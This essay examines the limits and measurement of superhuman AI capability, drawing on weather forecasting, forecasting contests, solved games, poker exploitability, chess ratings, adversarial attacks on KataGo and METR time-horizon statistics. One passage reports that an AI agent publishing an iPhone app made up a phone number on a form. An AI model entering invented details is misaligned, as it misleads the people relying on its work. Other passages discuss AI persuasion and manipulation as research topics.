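However, a limit on prediction doesn't always limit performance. Professional pinball players mostly avoid the chaotic part of the board by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it at ramps that score points and bring it back. An agent can sometimes control a chaotic system, too. A double pendulum swings unpredictably when left alone, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. AI Impacts holds that no intelligence could forecast the weather more than ten days ahead, but suggests that someone could still influence it by seeding clouds and adjusting the plan every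 day.

People make plans despite chaos. To show that a machine couldn't plan much better, someone would have to show that people have already found most of the useful regularities in the world. It would be surprising if they had, given how many they have found in the last century.

### Whether long-range goals reward intelligence

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), apply a similar argument to running companies and countries. Detailed weather models forecast the next few days much better than simple ones, but their advantage shrinks for later dates until no model beats a rule of thumb such as the average for the season. Barak and Edelman expect the advantage of superior information processing to shrink in the same way for strategic plans that take years to play out. They therefore doubt that a firm run entirely by AI would have much of an advantage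 over one with a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers.

Barak and Edelman's evidence includes scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.2 for doctors, who earned a third as much. If processing information were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

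The Swedish data is fairly weak support. AI Impacts points out that a trade-off between intelligence and charisma would produce the same pattern. The data also covers only differences among people, so it can't show what would happen far outside the human range. Edelman agreed, in the LessWrong discussion of *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, that the point about chief executives might be the weakest in the article. AI Impacts accepts that extra intelligence helps less as a system becomes less predictable, but adds that good rules of thumb may be hard to find. It concludes that the advantage may be smaller than people expect, though not close to zero. One reader objected that even if most long-range plans failed, a machine would need only one that gave it a large advantage.

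Barak and Edelman add that long-range skill is hard to train. Suppose a system receives a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. The system will reach the reward about 37% of the time in a 100-step task, but only 0.004% in a 1,000-step task. This problem affects one method of training and is less serious when the system can get feedback along the way.

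Much of Barak and Edelman's case depends on comparing AI with people who have AI to help them. But a human partner doesn't always add anything. They mention in a footnote that teams of people and chess engines used to beat engines alone, and that the major tournaments for such teams seem to have stopped once engines became so strong that the human was superfluous.

### Forecasting world events

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor used this kind of argument to make a testable prediction. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams with simple automated tools. They believe that such events have a high "irreducible error", meaning error from randomness in the events themselves, and that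 people are already close to that limit.

The Brier score, which measures error, makes the claim more precise. If an event has a true probability p and a forecaster gives it a probability q, the expected score is

2p(1 − p) + 2(q − p)²

If an event's true probability is p, the lowest possible expected Brier score, summed over both outcomes, is 2p(1 − p). Only error above that minimum depends on the forecaster. If p is 70%, a perfect forecaster will answer 70% and score 0.42 on average. Someone who answers 60% will score 0.44, which leaves very little room for improvement.

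However, as Sotala argued, how predictable something is depends partly on who is predicting it, so p isn't fixed. An election may look like a 70% chance to someone who has read the polls and a 95% chance to someone who understands the voters better. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) makes a similar argument in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, using the example of protein structure prediction. Accuracy had levelled off at about 40% before AlphaFold reached about 90%, which showed that the earlier limit applied only to humans.

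The forecasting site Metaculus has come closest to testing the prediction. In its FutureEval contests, a team of ten professional forecasters competes against a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer result is a statistical tie, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than 90% of the time if the teams were equally good. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

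AI did better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reported that on 20 August a bot called laertes led the summer contest with 661 points, ahead of the best human with 621. De Neufville, a forecaster who has worked with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. When the contest ended in September, AI systems took the top two places, and Agence France-Presse reported that no AI had won the Cup before.

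These results don't yet refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who allowed for AI that matched trained people. Winning one season of an open contest also takes some luck, and the FutureEval questions went beyond geopolitics (one in the spring was about how many cars Tesla would deliver). But the professionals lost nearly all of their lead within a year. A tie in summer 2026 doesn't show whether people are already close to the limit. If they are, the bots should now level off near the professionals' scores. Otherwise, the bots should pull ahead over the next few seasons.

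Results from a separate test, ForecastBench, suggest the same. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Some questions also come from prediction markets, and the test shows forecasters the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested, human or AI, had demonstrably beaten that price. A system could therefore score well on those questions by copying the market price.

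None of these contests can measure how much it is possible to improve on the best forecasters. As Scott Alexander explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise. A forecaster's score is meaningful only when compared with other forecasters' scores on the same questions.

### Persuading people against their interests

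Narayanan and Kapoor make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. That last condition matters because most persuasion experiments require little of their participants. In one evaluation of AI models they discuss, participants in some tests only had to say whether they believed a claim. In others, they could lose at most a £20 bonus, which went to charity, and people often give to charity without any persuasion.

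The evidence against this prediction is thinner than the evidence on forecasting. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a controlled 2025 study in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, had personal information about the people it debated and was more persuasive than human opponents in most of the debates. But people lose nothing by changing their opinion in a debate, so the study doesn't test the harder claim. The essay also mentions suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. These cases may involve the kind of harm Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, but we can't tell from them how often a chatbot would succeed or whether a skilled human manipulator would do better.

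Barak and Edelman are sceptical that greater intelligence makes an agent much better at manipulation, because being much cleverer than a dog doesn't help much in getting it to give up a bone. AI Impacts argues that chaos also limits manipulation. A machine might simulate someone's brain and test thousands of messages on the copy. But some brain activity is chaotic, so small errors in the simulation would become large in less than a second, and even a nearly perfect copy would soon stop behaving like the original. This would rule out the most extreme kind of manipulation, in which a machine works out exactly which words will control a particular person. It wouldn't rule out methods that depend on averages, such as sending a fraudulent message to a million people without knowing which of them will reply.

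## Abilities measured against perfect play and unsolved problems

Unlike forecasting contests, some games allow an absolute measurement, because researchers have worked out the result of perfect play and can calculate how far a player falls short of it. Unsolved problems also offer a standard that doesn't depend on human performance, since a machine that solves one has done something no person had done. Games allow more exact measurements, but of much narrower abilities.

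### Games with a known best result

Solving a game means working out how it ends when neither player makes a mistake. Checkers (draughts) has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) proved that perfect play leads to a draw.

One program worked backwards from the end of the game, calculating the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in all. A position with one piece is a win for its owner. Play from a two-piece position leads either to one of those wins or to a repetition, which is a draw, so the program could work out the two-piece positions, then use them to work out the three-piece ones, and so on. Another program searched forwards from the opening until it reached positions with known results. It could skip most of the game's positions because proving that a player can always draw requires only one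 good reply to each move an opponent might make. The forward search covered roughly 10^14 positions, or one in every five million.

*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) showed that Othello, which has about 10^28 positions, is also a draw. The proof also tested existing software. Edax, one of the strongest Othello programs, estimated the results of nearly three million positions that can arise after ten moves. Takizawa picked 2,587 of them whose estimated results, if correct, would prove the draw, and solved each one on a supercomputer. Every estimate was right, which suggests that the best programs were already close to perfect in ordinary openings. But Edax took a long time to solve some lopsided positions, and Takizawa suspects that its evaluations contain large, systematic errors in positions that rarely occur in real games.

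Each proof supplies a strategy that never loses from the opening position, but neither produced a player that wins as often as possible. The checkers proof doesn't always show how to win after an opponent's mistake, and Takizawa doesn't guarantee that the Othello program will take advantage of a blunder. When many moves preserve a draw, a strategy that only has to avoid losing can choose any of them, including those that make the opponent's task easy. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes a program that also distinguishes between better and worse draws. Once it had steered the game towards a promising draw, its opponent almost always made a mistake and lost.

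Perfect play therefore sets a ceiling on the result a player can guarantee. The number of games a player wins also depends on the opponents, and a fallible program that sets good traps may beat more people than a perfect one that doesn't. In checkers, the best human player may have come close to the ceiling. Marion Tinsley, the world champion, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, although his human opponents may have missed other chances to beat him.

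### Exploitability in poker

Poker needs a different measure, because players can't see each other's cards and luck decides many hands. A good strategy has to be unpredictable, so it gives a probability for each action in each situation. Its exploitability is how much worse than perfect play it would do, on average, against an opponent who knew all those probabilities and made the most of them. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, define the exploitability of a strategy σ as

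ε(σ) = v − u(σ, b(σ))

where b(σ) is the best response to σ, u is what σ wins on average against that response, and v is what a perfect strategy can guarantee. In two-player poker the players alternate positions, so v is zero over each pair of hands.

Exploitability is easy to calculate for rock, paper, scissors. Suppose a player chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, with one point at stake. An opponent who always chooses paper will win 40% of the games and lose 30%, gaining 0.1 points a game on average. Always choosing rock would break even, and always choosing scissors would lose 0.1. Paper is therefore the best response, and the strategy's exploitability is 0.1. An opponent who chose at random would not gain from this weakness on average, because every strategy breaks even against random choices.

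In poker, a program finds the best response to a player's strategy by working through every way a hand could go. At each possible ending, it uses the strategy's probabilities to work out which cards the player is likely to hold after betting that way, and so how much the opponent wins on average. It then works back to the start, keeping the most profitable action at each of the opponent's decisions and averaging the branches by probability everywhere else. The result is the most that any opponent can expect to win against that strategy.

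The smallest version of poker that people play competitively is two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet. It has 9.17 × 10^17 states, and a computer that checked three billion a second would need ten years to check them all. Johanson and colleagues found several shortcuts. For example, because a player's betting can't depend on cards that only the opponent has seen, a program can calculate the probabilities of the player's possible hands once and reuse them for each of the 1,326 pairs of cards the opponent might hold.

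This made it possible to show how close a program called Cepheus is to perfection. According to Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, its exploitability is 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, the big blind being the unit of stakes. They call the game "essentially" solved, because a lifetime of play couldn't distinguish Cepheus from a perfect player. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over a lifetime would have a standard error of

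5 / √61,000,000 ≈ 0.00064 big blinds

or 0.64 thousandths. Even the worst-case opponent would have about a one-in-20 chance of finishing behind.

This is a true upper bound, the kind developers of language models would like to have. No opponent, however intelligent, can expect to win more than a thousandth of a big blind per hand from Cepheus. The bound covers only games against Cepheus, so another program might still win more money from beginners than Cepheus would. Calculating it also requires the complete rules of the game and the program's probabilities in every situation, and nobody has the equivalent for a language model writing software.

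### Good results and hidden weaknesses

Bowling and colleagues also tested earlier programs against Cepheus. The table shows how many thousandths of a big blind per hand each program lost to Cepheus, and how many it would lose to a worst-case opponent.

| Program | Loss to Cepheus | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 22 | 235 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 19 | 441 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 11 | 135 |
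| Hyperborean 2011 | 8 | 106 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 9 | 37 |

Polaris narrowly beat professional players in 2008, but a worst-case opponent could have won ten times as much from it as Cepheus did. Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better than Polaris against Cepheus, but a worst-case opponent could have won nearly twice as much from it as from Polaris. Cepheus plays the same strategy against everyone, so it doesn't adapt to exploit an opponent's weaknesses.

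The difference is larger in no-limit hold'em, in which players can bet any number of their chips. The version in the main computer competition has more than 10^160 decision points, far too many to calculate exploitability exactly. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, therefore tested bots against a simple attacker. It estimates which cards the bot probably holds, then picks the action that would win the most on average if nobody raised again. Since the attacker plays by the rules, a worst-case opponent must win at least as much, so the attacker's winnings are a lower bound on the bot's exploitability.

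The attacker won more than three big blinds a hand from each of four leading programs, whereas a program that folded every hand would lose only 0.75. In the 2016 competition, the top three programs had finished within 0.024 big blinds a hand of one another. Because the competing programs had similar weaknesses, their results against one another showed almost nothing about how far they were from perfect play.

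A search for weaknesses can also miss ones that exist. Lisý and Bowling tested a poker program that took every card into account but considered only a few bet sizes. An attacker limited to those sizes lost about half a big blind per hand, even though an exact calculation showed that a better opponent using them could have won 0.09 big blinds per hand. When the attacker could choose from 56 sizes, it won 2.4 big blinds per hand.

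### Chess and the rating of perfect play

Nobody has solved chess. Takizawa speculates that it might be the next major game to be solved, but solving it may take theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers. For now, players have Elo ratings, which depend on their results against one another. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) puts Magnus Carlsen first among humans in December 2026 with 2804, 12 points ahead of Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura.

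The best chess engines are far stronger than the best human players. Seminar notes by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan (*CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday*, University at Buffalo, 2025) imply a rating in the 3600s for the engine Stockfish 17. A player rated 800 points below an opponent should score about 1%, the equivalent of two draws and 98 losses in 100 games. Comparisons between engine and human ratings are rough, because a rating measures strength only within a group of opponents, and engines and people mostly compete separately.

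Regan uses draws to estimate how much higher a rating could go. A player who draws half of the games against an opponent and loses the rest scores 25%, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 190 points. If Stockfish 17 could do that well against every possible opponent, no player could be rated much more than 190 points above it, which would put the maximum in the 3800s. Regan considers it plausible that the best engines are this good if they have enough time and vary their moves a little. Without that variation, an opponent who knew the engine's strategy could steer the game towards positions where it makes mistakes. Nobody can test an engine against every possible opponent, so the premise remains a conjecture.

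Draws also compress the top of the rating scale. If perfect play in chess leads to a draw, two players will draw more of their games as they approach perfection. Suppose a new engine beats its predecessor twice in 100 games and draws the other 98. It will score 51%, which is worth only seven rating points, even though it may have eliminated most of its predecessor's remaining mistakes. An engine could therefore be rated only slightly below perfect play even if its moves were much worse.

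Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, avoided this problem by rating players on their moves instead of their results. A strong engine gives a value to each available move, and a player's error is the value lost by choosing a worse one. In *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (2012), Regan fitted a line to data from players rated between 2200 and 2700:

rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error

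An average error of 0.0572 gives a rating of about 2690, and an average error of zero gives 3571. But in this calculation a "perfect" player is one who always agrees with Rybka 3, the engine that evaluated the moves. Stockfish 17's rating is above 3571, so either the estimate was too low or the two ratings aren't comparable.

Newer data hasn't settled the matter. Regan's seminar notes contain estimates ranging from 3193 to more than 5000, depending on which measure of quality and which curve he used. The highest assumes that a perfect player would always choose the engine's top-ranked move, although leading engines choose the same move only about 75% of the time. Regan warns that the engine analysis behind all these estimates has a playing strength of only about 3100 to 3200. This puts a ceiling on the test, because the analysis can easily distinguish people from engines but can't reliably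 judge moves by players stronger than itself.

### Superhuman programs with beginners' weaknesses

Go programs show how uneven a superhuman ability can be. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker to beat KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any person. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though human amateurs could beat the attacker. Its main trick was to lead KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, then to surround and capture the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late. A strong amateur learned the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

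The weakness has been hard to remove. A follow-up study in 2024 tried three defences, including training the program against such attacks, and newly trained attackers beat all of them.

KataGo's results against normal opponents still show that it is superhuman at Go as people play it, but the attacks show that its worst-case performance is far lower. Like Lisý and Bowling's poker attacker, the attacks give a lower bound on how exploitable the program is. Without an exact calculation, nobody knows how many other weaknesses remain. Edax's apparent errors in unusual Othello positions suggest that the problem isn't limited to Go. A program that learns or refines its judgement on normal games has little opportunity to correct mistakes in positions that hardly ever arise.

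### The width of the human range

The time machines took to pass through the human range may not show how wide that range is. Arthur Samuel's checkers program won a game against a capable player in 1963. A later program, Chinook, narrowly lost to Tinsley in 1992 and was much stronger than any human player by 1996. Checkers programs thus took more than three decades to pass through the whole range, but only about four years to pass through the last part of it. In limit hold'em, Polaris narrowly lost to professionals in 2007 and narrowly beat them in 2008, and Cepheus played almost perfectly by 2014.

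These dates depend on effort and hardware as well as on the width of the human range. The Chinook team took seven years to calculate the result of every checkers position with eight or fewer pieces, finishing in 1996. When they returned to the project in 2001, the same calculation took a month. If Samuel had had a modern computer, checkers programs would presumably have crossed the human range much faster, though the range would have been just as wide.

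Cepheus's games against the public provide a more direct measurement. Bowling and colleagues divided the 821 usernames with at least 500 games into five equal groups by their results in half of those games, then measured each group on the other half so that luck wouldn't inflate the top group's result. The bottom group lost 225 thousandths of a big blind per hand and the top group lost 87. The difference between these groups, 138, is larger than the 87 between the top group and near-perfect play.

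The best professionals would probably lose less than 87. Polaris, which was roughly level with them, lost 22. Untrained adults might lose more than the bottom group. The human range in this game therefore looks wide and the room for improvement above it small, at least against an opponent that doesn't exploit weaknesses.

Chess clearly has more headroom. Official human ratings run from 1400 to Carlsen's 2804, and Stockfish 17 is about 800 points above Carlsen. If Regan's maximum in the 3800s is right, the headroom above Carlsen is around 1,000 points, less than the range of human ratings. Draws compress the top of the scale, so this comparison may understate the headroom.

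### Unsolved problems as tests

For most work, nobody can calculate the best possible performance. Unsolved problems can test a system without that calculation. No model can have memorised the answer, and in mathematics a computer can often check whether a proposed solution is correct. Successes of this kind include the AI-produced proofs of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture and about the Navier–Stokes equations. Each gives a lower bound on what the system can do.

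The lower bound is more impressive if generations of specialists had failed to solve the problem than if hardly anyone had tried. Experts can also misjudge what is solvable. In 1997, the computer scientists Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer wrote that nobody was close to solving full-scale poker and that people probably never would. Bowling and colleagues published their solution of limit hold'em 18 years later.

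Solving a hard problem also doesn't always require a broad ability. In 1976, a computer-assisted proof showed that four colours are enough to give neighbouring countries different colours on any map. Like the checkers proof, it relied on people to devise a method and a computer to carry out a vast number of steps. The software that solved checkers can't do anything else. A language model that devises a proof itself gives much better evidence of general mathematical ability, but outsiders need to know what its human collaborators contributed.

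Judging a system by the problems it has solved also requires knowing about its failures, which developers rarely report. Ten solved problems would be remarkable if the system had attempted 12, but much less so if it had attempted 10,000. Even a complete list of failures would be hard to interpret, because a system that fails to prove a conjecture may lack the ability, or the conjecture may be false.

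Each unsolved problem can also be used as a test only once. After someone publishes a solution, it can enter the training data of later models, which may then answer correctly from memory. It is therefore hard to compare one year's models with the next, since they have to work on different problems of unknown relative difficulty. A solved game can be reused, so researchers can test any new limit hold'em program against Cepheus.

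### Open-ended tasks in the real world

Many valuable tasks are neither games nor proofs, and they have no maximum score. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving agents a small number of long, messy tasks in real settings and studying closely what the agents do. People may step in when an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA, gets in the way.

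In a trial, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to publish a simple iPhone app. The trial was meant to test how it handled Apple's procedures more than how it programmed. The agent had to publish a privacy policy, fill in forms and get the app through a review. It built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, at a cost of $25. Apple approved the app ten days later. By then the agent had spent about $975 checking for a decision, even though it had found a cheaper way to check partway through.

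The researchers had to intervene five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent couldn't find login details it already had. The records also showed problems that a pass-or-fail result would have hidden. When a form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up. The app's sound switch does nothing, and its App Store screenshot has visible formatting errors.

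Kapoor and colleagues describe such tests as a way to find the "upper bound" of what agents can achieve. They mean the best performance under favourable conditions, which is only a lower bound on the system's maximum capability.

A single success is also weak evidence of reliability. It can't confidently rule out a success rate as low as 5%, since an agent with that rate would still pass its only attempt one time in 20. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting the success rate over many attempts where possible, but that quickly becomes expensive. In another open-world evaluation, Anthropic spent about $20,000 to have Claude agents build a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions for a computer.

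The reactions to that compiler show how hard it is to judge work that has no maximum score. The compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Enthusiasts saw months of expert engineering done in days, while critics found the compiler much worse than what a competent specialist would have produced. Both could be right, because the enthusiasts were comparing the agents with earlier agents and the critics were comparing the compiler with professional software.

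Kapoor and colleagues reviewed other evaluations of this kind. Agents could stay on track through long programming projects, but they were unreliable when they had to use a computer by looking at the screen, and could handle only tasks ten to a hundred times shorter than their text-based ones. The reports can't support a precise ranking of agents, because most describe only a few runs, and results may vary more between runs of the same agent than between different agents. Repeating a test a year later doesn't give a clean comparison either, because the new agent may find an account of the earlier attempt online.

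## What capability scales say beyond the hardest test

Capability scales place AI systems and tasks on a single line, so that a model from 2024 and a model from 2026 can have comparable scores even if they attempted few of the same questions. The statistics come from item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. How far anyone can extend the line past the hardest test depends on what the units mean and on whether the best systems still fail some of the tasks.

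### From scores to a common scale

In item response theory, the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applies this idea to whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's discrimination, meaning how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. The logistic function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1:

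σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty will score 50%, a model two units higher will score 88%, and a model one unit lower will score 27%.

Nobody knows C, D or α in advance, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the available scores at once. Models can then be compared even if they never took the same test. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark, model B scores 88% on the easy one and 50% on a hard one, and model C scores 88% on the hard one. If α is 1 for both benchmarks, the hard one is two units harder than the easy one, and model C is four units above model A.

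The units are arbitrary, since adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. The value for OpenAI's GPT-5 on the ECI was at first 2.7 and is now 150, only because Epoch AI changed the convention.

The formula also magnifies differences between scores near the top of each benchmark. If α is 1, raising a score from 50% to 51% takes 0.04 units of capability, while raising it from 98% to 99% takes 0.7. A score of 100% would need infinite capability. So when two models score near 100% on a benchmark, the estimated distance between them can depend on a handful of questions, some of which may have the wrong answer in the answer key.

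### Difficulty measured in hours

METR's time horizon uses the same kind of curve, but with difficulty measured by how long a task takes people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it after timing people with relevant expertise on a mixture of existing and new tasks. If a task takes people a time t, a model's chance of completing it is

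P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

where h is the model's time horizon and β is the slope of its curve. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, it treats every doubling of task length as an equal step in difficulty.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the human completion times come from contractors with about five years of relevant experience, who get the same instructions as the AI agents and work as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the 228 tasks had no usable measurement, so METR used an expert's estimate instead.

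The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. The contractors who were timed were new to each project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do whatever an experienced employee does in two hours. The tasks are also tidier than most work, because software has to be able to score the results.

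The 50% success rate that defines a model's time horizon is partly an average over easy and hard tasks of the same length. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Repeated attempts at the same task therefore add less information than independent attempts would.

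### Why a perfect score gives no upper bound

Suppose that a model's chance of completing a task of t hours is

1 / (1 + t/h)

which is METR's formula with one particular slope. The model attempts ten tasks that each take people 16 hours, and it completes them all. The chance of that result is

[1 / (1 + 16/h)]^10

If h were 16 hours, the model would have an even chance on each task and would complete all ten only once in 1,024 tries, so a horizon that short is very unlikely. The chance of completing all ten reaches 5% when the chance on each task is 74%, which requires a horizon of about 46 hours. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the horizon is longer than that.

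A similar calculation can't set an upper limit on the horizon, because longer horizons always fit a perfect score better. A horizon of 1,000 hours would produce a perfect score 85% of the time, and a horizon of a million hours would produce one almost every time.

The table shows how the bounds change if the model fails some of the tasks. Each bound has 95% confidence on its own.

| 16-hour tasks completed | Lower bound | Upper bound |
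|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 46 hours | none |
| 9 of 10 | 25 hours | 3,100 hours |
| 5 of 10 | 4.6 hours | 56 hours |

One failure is enough to produce an upper bound, but a bound of 3,100 hours, about a year and a half of full-time work, is too high to be useful. Getting a useful one requires tasks that the model often fails. The calculation also assumes that the curve has the right shape and that the model failed because the task was too hard, not because of a software fault.

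Claude Opus 4.6 came close to this situation in early 2026, which is why the interval around its 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra reports that 19 software tasks in the suite took people more than eight hours, and that the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, leaving only five that were consistently too hard for it. Cotra adds that the human times for the longest tasks were also the most likely to be guesses.

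In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May, the suite was too easy again. METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the tasks were 16 hours or longer. METR then warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

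### METR's harder tasks

METR's November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment and colleagues also introduce an index called the MCI, which has its own statistical model.

The new suite has longer tasks, so estimates for the best models should depend less on the shape of the fitted curve. But horizons measured on the old and new suites aren't exactly comparable, because the tasks changed as well as the models.

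METR also gave models work that software can't score, such as designing evaluations and making philosophical arguments, and the results were weaker. Newsroom America describes a likely reason. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. A computer can check success at once in coding and mathematics, but a new research direction may take months to prove right or wrong, so models get little practice at choosing one.

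Other evidence supports this. In earlier work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when software scored it. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, but warned that these measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, so the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check.

The models' judgement appears to lag behind their coding, but this is still uncertain. METR's employees may set a higher standard for a new evaluation than for a working program, and a few kinds of task can't represent judgement in general. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tasks but told reporters that much more work was needed. Nobody can yet convert the results into hours to measure the lag.

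### Errors in the human times

The time horizon can be no more accurate than the human times it is based on. METR's original analysis treats each of these times as exactly known, even if only a few people completed the task or an expert guessed the time. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data without that assumption in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. Allowing for random errors widened the confidence intervals by only 14%, because overestimates of task length tend to offset underestimates.

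An error in the same direction on every task would matter much more. If the contractors were all unusually fast or all unusually slow, by about as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The true value for Opus 4.6, estimated at 12 hours, could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

METR's task times may be too short or too long. METR averages only successful attempts, which leaves out people who worked for a long time and then failed, so some tasks probably look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. But METR believes its times are probably too long for an expert who already knows the project.

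The growth rate is much less sensitive to these errors, because doubling every horizon doesn't change the doubling time. The rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. One error that might affect it more is that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the longest tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data.

### The shape of the curve

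METR's formula assumes that doubling a task's length always adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data. They also estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, then compared that difficulty with the time the task takes humans.

The relationship was close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person half an hour was hardly more difficult for the models than one that takes a few minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new curves also predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's did.

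This correction mostly affects older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes and barely changes the estimates for the strongest models. The uncertainty about untested tasks matters more. If tasks between 30 and 300 hours were equally difficult for AI, a small improvement could take a model's horizon from 30 hours to 300, but if difficulty rose steeply, even a large improvement might hardly change it. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the existing line, so a good fit for tasks of up to a day is weak evidence about tasks that take a month.

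Lewis gives a strange example of how much the curve's shape matters, in which a better record produces a lower estimate. If someone edits the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it failed, its estimated horizon falls by about 25%. This happens because one slope has to fit both short and long tasks. Removing the failures on short tasks makes the whole curve steeper, so it crosses 50% success at a shorter task length.

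How long a task takes humans predicts AI success well on METR's software tasks, but it may also be a poor measure of difficulty for other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies in which it predicted success poorly, one by METR on understanding videos and one by other researchers on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A fitted curve will still produce a horizon for such tasks, but the horizon won't help much in predicting which ones a model can do.

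### Order without distance

Lewis accepts that these scales put models in roughly the right order. A model that does better across many tests is probably more capable. But Lewis objects that the scales can't show how much more capable it is, or whether progress is speeding up.

Lewis gives time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If each extra minute represented the same amount of capability, the 426-minute gain would be greater than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same gain is about 1.3 doublings, which looks like an ordinary upgrade.

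The logarithmic scale seems more sensible, but the data can't show that it is right. Lewis suggests that the time a person needs grows exponentially with a task's difficulty. METR's engineers were about ten times faster than outside contractors on tasks from METR's codebase, but few people would conclude that they were ten times as capable. If time does grow this way, exponential growth in horizons could reflect steady growth in ability. Lewis also allows that time may be what matters, in which case capability is growing exponentially.

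The ECI has a different problem, since its distances between models come from the logistic function. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores equally well but space the models differently. Lewis concedes that this mostly affects small details. A more serious worry is that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. If newer benchmarks spread similar models further apart, steady progress can look like acceleration. The discrimination parameter α is meant to correct for this, but does so only if all benchmarks have curves of exactly the same shape, apart from their position and steepness.

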